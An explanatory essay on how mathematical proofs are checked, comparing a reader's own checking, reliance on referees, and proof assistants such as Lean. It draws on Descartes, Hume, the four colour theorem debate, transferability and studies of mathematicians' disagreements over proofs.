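# Checking a proof yourself, or trusting a second expert or a proof assistant

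## What does it take to check a proof, and who can do it?

A mathematical proof starts from accepted statements and reaches a new one, the theorem, through steps that each follow from what came before. If the starting statements are true and every step holds, the theorem is true. Checking a proof means determining whether every step holds. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem can check the proof themselves, trust another mathematician who has checked it, or use a proof assistant, a computer program that tests every step of a proof people have written out in full detail.

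Deciding how to check a proof became more urgent in 2026, when proof assistants accepted proofs millions of lines long that no person had read in full. Mathematicians who want to build on such a result have to decide how far they can rely on the program's check in place of a human reader's.

### Informal and formal proofs

The usual example of a proof shows that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers, multiplied by itself, gives exactly 2. In *The Seventeen Provers of the World*, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk counts it as one of the two proofs that people always use to show non-mathematicians what a proof is. *What does a formal proof look like?*, a short guide to machine-checked proofs from Trustworthy Systems, gives the argument in half a page.

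Suppose that √2 is a fraction, and write it in lowest terms as a/b, so that no whole number above 1 divides both a and b. Squaring both sides and multiplying by b² gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. Then a is even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and by the same reasoning b is even. But then 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts a/b being in lowest terms, so √2 is not a fraction.

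Anyone with school algebra can check this proof in a few minutes and follow it as a whole, so it is surveyable. It is also informal, like the proofs mathematicians publish, and leaves some steps for a trained reader to fill in. It assumes that odd numbers have odd squares, and a reader who doubts this has to supply the line (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. It also assumes that every fraction has a lowest form, a small theorem that mathematicians generally prove by induction. Wiedijk debated with a colleague, Michael Beeson, whether a proof about √2 must therefore contain its own induction, and eventually agreed that a reader may take the existence of a lowest form as background knowledge.

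A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed logical language, so a machine, or a patient person who doesn't know what the symbols mean, can check each step by comparing strings of symbols. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition, which goes back about a century to the German mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the theorem. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper in that form.

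Metamath, a system with a public library of fully formal proofs, shows what the half page turns into. Metamath Proof Explorer's *sqrt2irrlem* (2001) contains only the core of the argument: if √2 = A/B, with A an integer and B a positive whole number, then A/2 is an integer and B/2 a positive whole number as well. (One could then go on halving for ever, which is impossible.) This core alone takes 48 numbered steps. A human reader squares both sides and clears the fraction in one go. The formal proof arrives at 2B² = A² only at step 19, after lines which establish that 2 is a number, that B is not 0 and that B² is not 0, since otherwise nobody would be entitled to divide by B² and cancel it. The remark that a is even because a² is even corresponds to these lines, put into words:

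- Step 26: A²/2 is an integer.
- Step 27: If A is an integer, then A/2 is an integer exactly when A²/2 is.
- Step 28: So, for this A, A/2 is an integer exactly when A²/2 is.
- Step 29: So A/2 is an integer.

The mathematical content is in step 27, which cites another theorem proved separately in the library. The remaining steps are bookkeeping, but a formal proof requires them.

An ordinary proof leaves out a lot. In *Ten Formal Proof Sketches*, Wiedijk took the proof that √2 is irrational from a classic textbook by G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright and put it almost word for word into the language of Mizar, another proof assistant. Mizar marked errors on eight lines. To remove them, Wiedijk had to cite a library fact for nearly every claim, even 2 × (2 × c²) = (2 × 2) × c². The gaps are also not where a person would expect them. *Elementary Number Theory*, a tutorial chapter by the Lean community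 for the proof assistant Lean, calls it mathematically obvious that if √2 were a quotient of two integers, it would also be a quotient of two natural numbers, but adds that proving this formally requires some effort.

Not all formal proofs are readable. Trustworthy Systems prints two for the proof assistant Isabelle. One follows the half-page argument closely enough for an expert to read it. The other is a bare list of commands that is quicker to type but explains little, which the group thinks may be fine for someone who wants to know only what is proved, not how. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, says that formal proofs can be legible but the great majority are not.

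### Finding a proof and checking one

In the foreword to Wiedijk's collection the logician Dana Scott remarks that discovering a proof is a different matter from checking one that somebody else has offered. An episode from 1903 shows how far apart the two jobs can lie. On 31 October of that year the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, split it in two:

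2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The search was long. Cole worked out that any factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608, added similar conditions, and found no factor among the first sixteen million numbers. He then tried to write 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors as (x − y)(x + y). His conditions allowed various series of candidates for x. One series was 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384, and n = 287 gave x = 381,015,982,504, with y = 380,822,274,783.

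According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole said nothing at the meeting. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, multiplied the two factors together next to it, and the results agreed. When the mathematician E. T. Bell asked him in 1911 how long the search had taken, he replied, "Three years of Sundays." The story is Bell's, and *How Cole factored 2^67*, a draft history by shreevatsa, treats it with some caution.

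Checking the result takes one long multiplication. The checker needs no theory of remainders, and it doesn't matter how Cole found the factors or how many mistakes he made on the way. The multiplication shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, that is, not prime, but it doesn't show whether the two factors are themselves prime.

Mathematicians already believed that the number was composite. According to ProofWiki's *Factors of Mersenne Number M67*, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had shown this in 1876 without finding a divisor. Cole notes that Lucas's test for primes does not give a number's factors. So a reader of Lucas's result had to repeat the computation or, as shreevatsa points out, trust that someone else had done it without error. Errors were a real risk, since Cole reports that Lucas's calculations also indicated that 2⁸⁹ − 1 was composite, when it is prime.

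### Proof burden

The proof burden of a proof is the work and skill needed to check it to a given standard. It is different from the "burden of proof", which is about who has to show what in a dispute. Cole's factorisation has a tiny proof burden, although it took him years to find. The burden depends as much on the standard as on the proof. A textbook reader can check the √2 argument in minutes, but checking it down to the axioms means checking Metamath's 48 steps and the proofs of everything those steps cite.

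Long proofs are harder to check, and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, derives the existence of such theorems from Alan Turing's theorem that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of predicate logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the statement has a proof. If a computable formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any theorem n symbols long, a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Turing's theorem rules out such a procedure, so no such formula exists. Barendregt adds that the argument does not show that the theorems with enormously long proofs are interesting.

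A short proof may be hard to check because the writer has left more to the reader. Hardy and Wright prove that √2 is irrational in three sentences, but a reader who does not know that their condition "(a, b) = 1" means "a and b have no common factor" cannot begin to check the proof. Research papers may assume years of study. Filling the gaps lowers the skill a checker needs but increases the amount of work. In 2007, long before AI systems wrote formal proofs, Barendregt estimated that formalizing one page of ordinary mathematics took about five working days and produced about four pages.

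A proof can contain too much calculation for anyone to check by hand, however expert they are. Paulson points out that the claim "2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime" is of the same kind as the claim that 2 is prime, except that its proof includes an enormous computation. He also cites the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring the whole numbers with two colours. A computer settled it with a 200-terabyte proof, and a person can inspect only small samples of that proof at most.

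A proof may also rely on results proved elsewhere. A ten-page paper may use the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof, Barendregt notes, takes thousands of pages. Someone who checks every line of the ten pages has checked only that the theorem follows if the classification is right. Paulson reckons that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work.

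### What each kind of check leaves on trust

A person who checks a proof alone has seen every step on the page and, ideally, also sees why the theorem is true. They still have to trust the cited theorems and their own memory, because by the end of a long proof, what they remember of the early pages is mostly that they found them sound. They also have to trust their own attention. Paul Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher whose methods Cole drew on, wrote in 1886 that testing possible factors one after another was monotonous and demanded great care. He warned that anyone who skips a trial can be sure of the result only if they happen to find a divisor.

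Seelhoff offered a quicker test for primes and used it to declare 20,408,568,497 prime. shreevatsa went through the calculation line by line and found a mistake. The number is not prime, because it equals 9,719 × 2,099,863.

Someone who relies on another mathematician's check has seen the statement of the theorem and a report, from a journal's referee for instance, that the proof is correct. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning another person's word taken as a reason to believe. The person relying on it trusts that the expert is competent and honest and read the whole proof, and also depends on whatever the expert took on trust. *Trust Is a Tree*, a post about science journalism by the blogger 4gravitons, describes how such reliance spreads. In principle anyone can work through the proof of every theorem, but scientists manage it at best in their own specialty. A journalist who cannot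 make such checks asks someone they trust, and if that person recommends somebody else, the journalist comes to trust the second person too.

People who are told only that a theorem is true also can't tell whether its proof is good. Cole judged Seelhoff's published proof that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory", then confirmed by his own computation that the number is prime.

Someone who relies on a proof assistant has seen the formal statement, which is the theorem written in the program's language, and has seen the program accept the proof. They no longer have to worry about lapses of attention or steps left to the reader, but they have to trust the program and the computer that runs it. Barendregt raises the worry that a tool for checking proofs would itself need checking, and gives the usual answer, which is to make the kernel, the part that decides whether to accept a proof, small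 enough for a person to verify by hand.

Someone who relies on a proof assistant also trusts that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. When Wiedijk asked experts on seventeen systems for a proof that √2 is irrational, some of the systems had no real numbers, and therefore no √2. Their users proved instead that m² = 2n² holds for whole numbers only when m and n are both 0. A mathematician can see that this amounts to the same theorem, but the program has not checked that it does.

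Large proofs often mix these kinds of trust. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a program to check 1,936 configurations. The proof also required checking about ten thousand further cases by hand, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of that work. According to Paulson, people worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the part done by hand.

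## Do you know a theorem differently when you have checked the proof yourself?

Anyone who accepts the four colour theorem because of Appel and Haken's proof relies on a computation that nobody has followed by hand. Some philosophers think this makes the theorem something like an experimental result. Others think a person's knowledge of it is as mathematical as before and only the possible sources of error have changed. The dispute goes back to handwritten proofs.

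### Descartes on long deductions

In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, composed around 1628, René Descartes resolved to believe only what he could know with certainty. He thought that arithmetic and geometry were the only sciences that met this standard. De Pierris (2005), in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, traces through his work a distinction between intuition, in which an attentive mind grasps a truth in a single act, and deduction, which needs a series of such acts. A reader can see at once that a triangle has three sides, but can't grasp a long proof this way because the reader no longer has the early steps in mind by the end.

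Descartes gave the example of five magnitudes. Someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E, and can only work it out by remembering the earlier results. Descartes's remedy was to run through the chain repeatedly, until he could go from the first link to the last so quickly that he relied on memory for almost nothing and seemed to see the whole at once.

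After a few readings, most people can hold the whole proof that √2 is irrational in mind, with the two even numbers and the contradiction together. They can't do this with a proof of a hundred pages. Even with a short proof, someone who has misread a line may read faster each time and still misread it.

In *Content preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge quotes Descartes as saying of the links in a long deduction that we "only remember that we have taken them successively under review". On Burge's reading, Descartes thought such knowledge was more open to error than intuition but still certain, provided the premises were evident. Burge leaves certainty aside and agrees that the knowledge is a priori, which means that its justification does not depend on observation or experiment. Even so, a person who checks a long proof alone must trust, by the end, that they checked the earlier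 pages correctly.

### Hume's two arguments

David Hume took up the problem in 1739, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He granted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but argued that people make mistakes in applying them. How far to trust a result therefore depends on how often one's reasoning has been right before and on how intricate the problem is. Hume describes a mathematician with a new proof, whose confidence grows each time he runs over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. On this account, Descartes' rehearsal is a way of collecting evidence, and another person's check supplies more evidence of the same sort.

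Hume's other example is merchants with long accounts, who rely on the "artificial structure of the accompts" rather than on the certainty of numbers or the accountant's skill alone. This structure makes the result more likely to be correct than skill could. He probably meant double-entry bookkeeping, where a mistake usually makes two totals disagree.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, calls this part of Hume's case the Uncertainty Argument and accepts it for calculations. Suppose you will lose $1,000 if you solve a quadratic equation incorrectly, and you have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past. Insurance against a mistake is then worth $50 to you, even though the method itself never fails. Hume went further and said that all knowledge becomes probability in this way, even the addition of two small numbers. Millican thinks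 that is open to dispute, since people may not be prone to the same kind of slip with truths they grasp immediately.

The argument depends on distinguishing the claim that the equation has a certain solution, which is a necessary truth, from the claim that you applied the method correctly this afternoon, which is about you. De Pierris points out that Hume treats the second claim like any other matter of fact, to be supported by experience. If you check a proof yourself, you still need evidence of that kind, but it has to come from your own record rather than someone else's.

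Hume then made a much stronger claim, which Millican calls the Regress Argument. He argued that after estimating your reliability, you must also ask how reliable you are at making such estimates, then how reliable you are at judging that, and so on without end. Hume thought each new doubt weakened belief further, until none remained. He said he could find no error in this reasoning, but he did not expect anyone to live by its conclusion, because nature compels people to keep believing things.

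Critics have found at least two. One is in the arithmetic, which Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, work through for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Let A be the claim that the sum is 500,500, and let B be your judgement that A is probably true. Say that A has probability 0.9 if B is right and 0.5 if B is wrong. As long as you are sure of B, your confidence in A is 0.9. If you start to doubt B and give it only 0.9, the rule for combining the two cases is

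P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

which comes to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. Doubting the judgement behind B in the same way brings P(A) down to 0.844, and the next doubt takes off less again. The series settles at 5/6, the number x for which x = 0.9x + 0.5(1 − x).

Readers who thought that Hume's regress ends at zero kept only the first half of the formula and multiplied 0.9 by itself repeatedly, which gives about 0.35 after ten factors and keeps shrinking. They left out the chance that the sum is right even if your opinion of your arithmetic is wrong. With other numbers, the doubts can even raise your confidence in A. If the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and you start by thinking each judgement is as likely to be wrong as right, your confidence rises towards 0.6 as you add more doubts.

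Most recent Hume scholars would say that this arithmetic does not address Hume's argument, because by "probability" he meant something like the force or liveliness of a belief. Millican's own objection, that reason does not oblige anyone to start the regress, does not depend on what Hume meant by the word. You can sensibly estimate your reliability at quadratics because you have a record to go on. To correct that estimate, you would need new information, such as a record of how accurate your past estimates of your own reliability were. Few people have such a record. Those who do might change how much they would pay for the insurance, but they would hardly change their answer to the equation. At higher levels of the regress, there is no more information to consult. Hume left the regress out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that he had seen the fault.

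Without the regress, Hume's argument is moderate and hard to answer. Someone who has checked a proof alone is somewhat less than certain of the theorem, and one has to measure how much less.

### The four colour theorem as an experiment

Appel and Haken's 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem made philosophers ask whether relying on a machine adds a new kind of uncertainty or only more of the old kind. Appel and Haken argued by contradiction, assuming that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They drew up a list of configurations, or arrangements of neighbouring countries, and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that a map containing any configuration on the list could not be the smallest. Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 with four cases, and failed. Appel and Haken's list was far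 longer, and the computer worked on it for over a month.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematics is. As *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning, proofs had always been convincing, and people could survey and formalize them. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and could be formalized, but no person can survey it in a lifetime. To get from the computer's output to the theorem, a mathematician therefore has to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. According to Tymoczko, that is an assumption about a piece of equipment, and people can support it only as they support the accuracy of a telescope or a scale. So mathematicians know the four colour theorem a posteriori, that is, partly by experience, and it is the first theorem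 they have known in that way. He concluded that mathematics now contains experiments, and that mathematicians can no longer claim a degree of certainty for their theorems that natural science cannot reach.

Much of this depends on what "survey" means, and Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko sometimes uses it for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction between global surveyability, where one grasps why the steps are enough to prove the theorem, and local surveyability, where one can verify each step. A reader can survey Appel and Haken's proof globally, since the paragraph above gives its plan, but no human can verify every step.

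But one person may also be unable to survey a proof locally when no computer is involved. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) notes that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and that no one person has been able to follow all of it. If Tymoczko's argument shows that the four colour theorem rests on experience, it seems to show the same for the classification. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that consequence in 1980. They argued that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it, so the four colour proof was not new in this respect.

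Paul Teller replied the same year, arguing that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. In Teller's view, people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when it is too complicated for a particular reader to follow, and so is a computer's proof if the program uses the methods people use. He understood worries about bugs as worries that the proof may be wrong.

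Teller seems right about what a proof is, but that does not settle what someone knows who has not followed the proof. Dag Prawitz's later position is more helpful here. He agrees with Tymoczko that someone who accepts a theorem because a computer did the calculations knows it only a posteriori, but he does not agree that this makes the knowledge less secure. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's report of the same thing. The kind of justification people have is separate from the chance that they are wrong, and Tymoczko had inferred the second from the first.

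Working mathematicians were divided mostly over the chance of error. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe in a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation. Lipton (2009), a computer scientist, writes in *the four color theorem* that he tends to believe the proof, though he has no first-hand knowledge of it and settles neither doubt. He believes it because he knows Appel's son, who had described helping with the programming, and because he thinks someone like Haken "deserves to be right", since Haken used to say that he and Appel had done only the last 20 percent of the work.

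Appel answered that anyone worried about the computer could write a short program, type in the inputs and run the check again. In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked details of the proof and found an error. Appel and Haken judged that it did not threaten the result, and in 1986 they published a routine for correcting such errors.

### Memory, machines and other people

Burge rejects even the part of Tymoczko's argument that Prawitz accepts. His 1998 argument starts from memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician wonders whether she has already proved a certain lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. She has not tested her memory by experiment, and she will not list its reliability among the premises in her paper. Her belief in the lemma rests on the reasoning she remembers. She could be misremembering, and she has to look again if she finds a reason to think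 so, but until then she can rely on her memory without testing it.

Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain how Burge extends this to machines. Burge counts memory as a "rational resource", something people reason with, and he counts eyesight as one too when someone uses it to read a proof. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning. Appel and Haken's program went through the configurations as they would have, only faster and without fatigue, and they could have said at any moment what it was doing. So on Burge's account, the program was doing their reasoning for them, and they could accept its output a priori unless they found a reason to think the machine was malfunctioning.

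One might object that experience does play a part, because engineers tested the computer to establish that it worked. Duede and Davey reply that the tests show the machine can carry out the reasoning, but the reasoning itself supports the theorem. Even if they are right, this does little to help a person decide whether to believe a particular result. Burge's entitlement lapses as soon as there is a reason for doubt, and people nearly always have one for long programs, as they do for long proofs. His argument is about the kind of justification they have, but the strength of that justification depends on the error rate, as it did for Hume.

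The argument also applies only where people understand what the resource is doing. Burge imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, we have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey extend this to neural networks, the systems behind current AI, because people cannot trace the workings of a trained network as steps of reasoning. Suppose a network had always been right about whether a graph can be coloured with four colours, and its output now was that every graph in Appel and Haken's list can be. That output would be strong evidence, but only because of the network's track record.

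Their solution relies on the difference between finding a proof and checking it. If the network writes out a proof and a separate program tests every step by rules that people understand, it no longer matters how the network found the proof, just as it did not matter how Cole found his two factors. They conclude that someone can know a theorem a priori by relying on such a checker, even when an opaque system found the proof and no human could survey it.

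The same gap also weakens Tymoczko's case. Appel and Haken wrote their code for a single theorem, so anyone who accepted the result was trusting code that had done nothing else. A proof assistant uses the same kernel for every theorem, so people need to study the kernel only once. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem that a proof assistant checked in full, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) now lists the theorem alongside other formalized ones. Tymoczko's example therefore no longer depends on trust in a special-purpose program. But people still accept the theorem because a physical machine displayed a particular result, and someone who has read a proof through is not in that position.

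Paulson wrote in 2023 that we have to accept the older proof at least partly on faith, but that this has not made mathematics an empirical science. As evidence, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Huge calculations agreed with it, but no mathematician accepted them as a proof.

### Taking someone's word for it

Most people who believe the four colour theorem have heard that it is true but have neither read the proof nor run the program. Burge also compares this to memory, arguing that both can pass a belief along without becoming part of its justification. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of such a "purely preservative" process, which among other things "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". The comparison is less convincing here than it was for machines, because other people, unlike my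 memory, may want credit for a theorem or may announce it before they have finished checking.

In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that, for n above 2, no nth power is the sum of two nth powers, and that he had a marvellous proof that the margin was too small to hold. The first published proof, by Andrew Wiles with help from Richard Taylor, appeared in 1995. Longworth (*In the Margins*, 2015) asks whether anyone could have known the theorem before then by taking Fermat at his word.

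Fermat's record was excellent but not perfect. He believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, and at one point said he had a proof. In 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that 2^(2⁵) + 1, which is 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. Longworth does not think one mistake disqualifies a witness, since we learn every day from people who are sometimes wrong. A more serious problem is that Fermat probably did not know the theorem himself. He never mentioned the general claim in any other surviving paper, and he later challenged other mathematicians to prove the cases n = 3 and n = 4, which suggests he had lost confidence in the rest. If speakers can pass on only knowledge they have, Fermat probably could not have passed on knowledge of the theorem.

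The objection applies to Fermat rather than to testimony in general. A referee who has read and understood a correct proof knows the theorem, and if testimony can ever give people knowledge, it is hard to see why the referee's testimony would not. Longworth points out that anyone who thinks it does not has to say what is special about mathematics. He also allows that the person with the proof may be better off in some respect other than knowing, an answer many mathematicians would find natural. That person may understand why the theorem is true or be able to use the method on another problem, and neither ability comes from being told that the theorem is true.

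Specialists, too, often have no option but to take another's word. John Hardwig, who described this condition as epistemic dependence in the 1980s, saw two ways to make sense of it. Either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community as a whole knows them. The classification of finite simple groups is a close example. People have read each part of the proof, but anyone who denies that we can know something by trusting those readers must say that no individual knows the classification is true.

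### Proofs that convince without trust

Mathematicians nevertheless reject some arguments that are more reliable than proofs they publish, and Easwaran tries to explain why. His main example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a number p, one picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. The calculation never shows a prime to be composite, but if p is composite, it shows this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4¹⁵ chance of passing the test with fifteen random picks, which is less than one in a billion. The philosopher Don Fallis had argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject evidence this strong while accepting the proof of the classification, which almost certainly contains some invalid steps.

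Easwaran argues that a published proof and a Miller–Rabin argument differ in what a reader has to take on trust from the author. He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert who considers its steps will become convinced by them alone, wherever they came from. A published proof may skip steps and still be transferable, provided that experts can see how to fill them in. A Miller–Rabin argument isn't transferable, because the fifteen numbers the author prints are evidence only if she chose them at random. Even a composite number has plenty of smaller numbers that fail to show that it is composite, and a dishonest author could print fifteen of those, so the reader has to trust her.

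Jeffrey Jackson disputes this in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), arguing that random tests do transfer on any suitable definition of transferability, since a reader can pick fifteen numbers of his own and run the test again. Easwaran had already considered this and thought it transferred something else, because the reader's new run has different steps. He calls such a result reproducible, like a laboratory finding, and leaves open whether that should be enough for mathematics.

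By his own account, transferability does nothing for a solitary mathematician, who knows how she picked her numbers. It benefits a community, because nobody has to be an authority and later readers can catch mistakes that earlier ones missed. Members don't have to check every step, as long as someone who doubts a step could check it. A topologist who needs a fact from algebra will usually take an algebraist's word for it, and insist on checking for herself only in the core of her own research.

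Proofs by computer are a borderline case, because a reader can study the program, run it again and examine any stretch of the calculation, but will never go through all of it. Easwaran thinks this fits mathematicians' hesitation about such proofs. For example, Thomas Hales relied heavily on computers to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed his proof for several years and accepted only the part that did not use a computer.

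A proof can convince the experts and still be wrong. Easwaran mentions the early nineteenth century, when specialists in the theory of functions arguably accepted invalid steps. Silvia De Toffoli has built an account of mathematical justification around such cases. On her view, a mathematician can be justified in believing a theorem by an argument that others can share and check, that meets the standards of the field, and that trained people have examined and accepted as a proof, even if it later turns out to contain a mistake. This account fits what mathematicians do better than Descartes' standard does, and it allows for Hume's point about human error without his regress. It also means that checking a proof yourself gives you the same fallible kind of justification you could have had from a careful colleague, along with whatever understanding you gain by checking.

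### Friedman on appeals to authority

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles with new mathematical results, many with proofs in Lean. The same day, people called the problems solved. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objected to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

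Friedman takes his standard from Descartes, who would accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. That is impractical in most of life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians are in the rare position of being able to do it. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when compelled. The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) had already connected this picture with Easwaran's transferability. In Friedman's view, Lean mechanizes the skeptic, and a certificate from it is a poor substitute for a human one. He uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the fact that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets the circle in three, and failing will convince them.

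The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, says that mathematics has historically tied the validity of a statement closely to people's understanding of it, and that the purpose of a system like Lean is to separate the two. Hales, whose first concern is that mathematics should be reliable, has similar reasons to value formal proof. Neither denies that Friedman gains something by working through the line and the circle himself.

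His use of the word "know" is harder to defend. Trusting Lean is an appeal to authority in that the believer has not followed the steps, but the authority is unusual because a skeptic can rerun the check without relying on anyone's word. And if nobody knows a theorem until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves, then a topologist who uses a result from algebra without studying its proof does not know it either, whether Lean or a referee checked it.

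## How often do careful readers miss errors, and what does a second reader add?

Nobody can directly count the errors that referees miss, because a faulty proof that nobody has caught looks just like a correct one. Researchers in mathematics education have instead given mathematicians short arguments, asked whether each one is valid, and compared the answers.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

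Writers on proof have often assumed that mathematicians agree about which proofs are valid. In 2003 the education researchers Annie and John Selden credited mathematicians with "remarkably uniform agreement" on this, although the Seldens had tested only students. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tested the claim on 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England.

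Each person sat alone and read six short proofs, with no time limit, on a screen with hidden cameras that recorded where they looked. Four of the proofs were students' attempts at the same theorem, and the researchers presented the other two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. After each proof, the reader chose "valid" or "invalid" and rated their certainty from 0 (a total guess) to 4 (complete certainty).

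Three of the six proofs contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected those three, but the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed among themselves about the other three, and they split six to six on Proof 5. An editor who sent Proof 5 to two of the twelve at random would have received opposite verdicts more often than not, since 36 of the 66 possible pairs disagreed. Keith Weber had found milder disagreement in 2008 among eight mathematicians who read the four student proofs. All eight agreed about two of the proofs, one person dissented on another, and two dissented on the remaining one.

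Some of the objections in the Loughborough study were about style, but others were mathematical. One mathematician thought that Proof 5 defined eʸ as the limit of (1 + y/n)ⁿ. Textbooks usually define the logarithm as an integral, use it to define the exponential function, and then prove that limit. She said "I bet it works", but she could not tell what the author was assuming and what he or she was proving. Another mathematician said the proof was probably valid but complained about the calculus hidden "under the hood".

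Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for such splits. Some readers may have spotted a problem that others missed, in which case a short conversation should bring them to agree, or they may all have understood the argument but held it to different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tried something close to that conversation in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement, with applied mathematicians more willing than pure mathematicians to accept it. They then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept to their verdict. For this proof, then, most of the disagreement seems to come from different standards rather than oversights.

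Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong consensus on the ordinary ones, which suggests that mathematicians do not disagree about proofs in general. They disagreed about an argument by picture and one that used a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and expected that colleagues might judge them differently.

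Eye movements in the Loughborough study suggest what careful reading involves. Students and mathematicians each spent about six minutes looking at formulas over the six proofs. This was 55% of the students' reading time but 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other.

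In the eye-tracking study, half of a mathematician's reading time had passed, on average, before they first looked at the last line of the proof, so they did not begin by skimming. Mathematicians in Weber's interviews, however, had said that they first read a proof through for the big picture and then went back for the details. The proofs in the eye-tracking study may have been too short to need an overview. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about any account of checking that comes only from the person who did it, including a referee's report.

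A reader can also reach the correct verdict without checking the proof well. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

None of these studies gives a miss rate for research papers. The proofs were at undergraduate level, and the readers knew they were supposed to look for faults. Experts did well with clear mistakes in a few lines of argument, but that is weak evidence of how well they would do deep into a long paper.

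### What a referee reads

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight publishers' employees, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. Most papers get one such report. Editors told him that a second would waste a colleague's time because refereeing is so laborious. They ask for more only when a result is especially important, the journal is a leading one, or the paper draws on several fields.

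His interviewees said the average job takes eight to ten hours, compared with the two to six hours that studies report for other disciplines. One had spent 50 hours on a paper and did not think that unusual. Another had once spent six weeks doing nothing else. One editor said that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could read through all the details.

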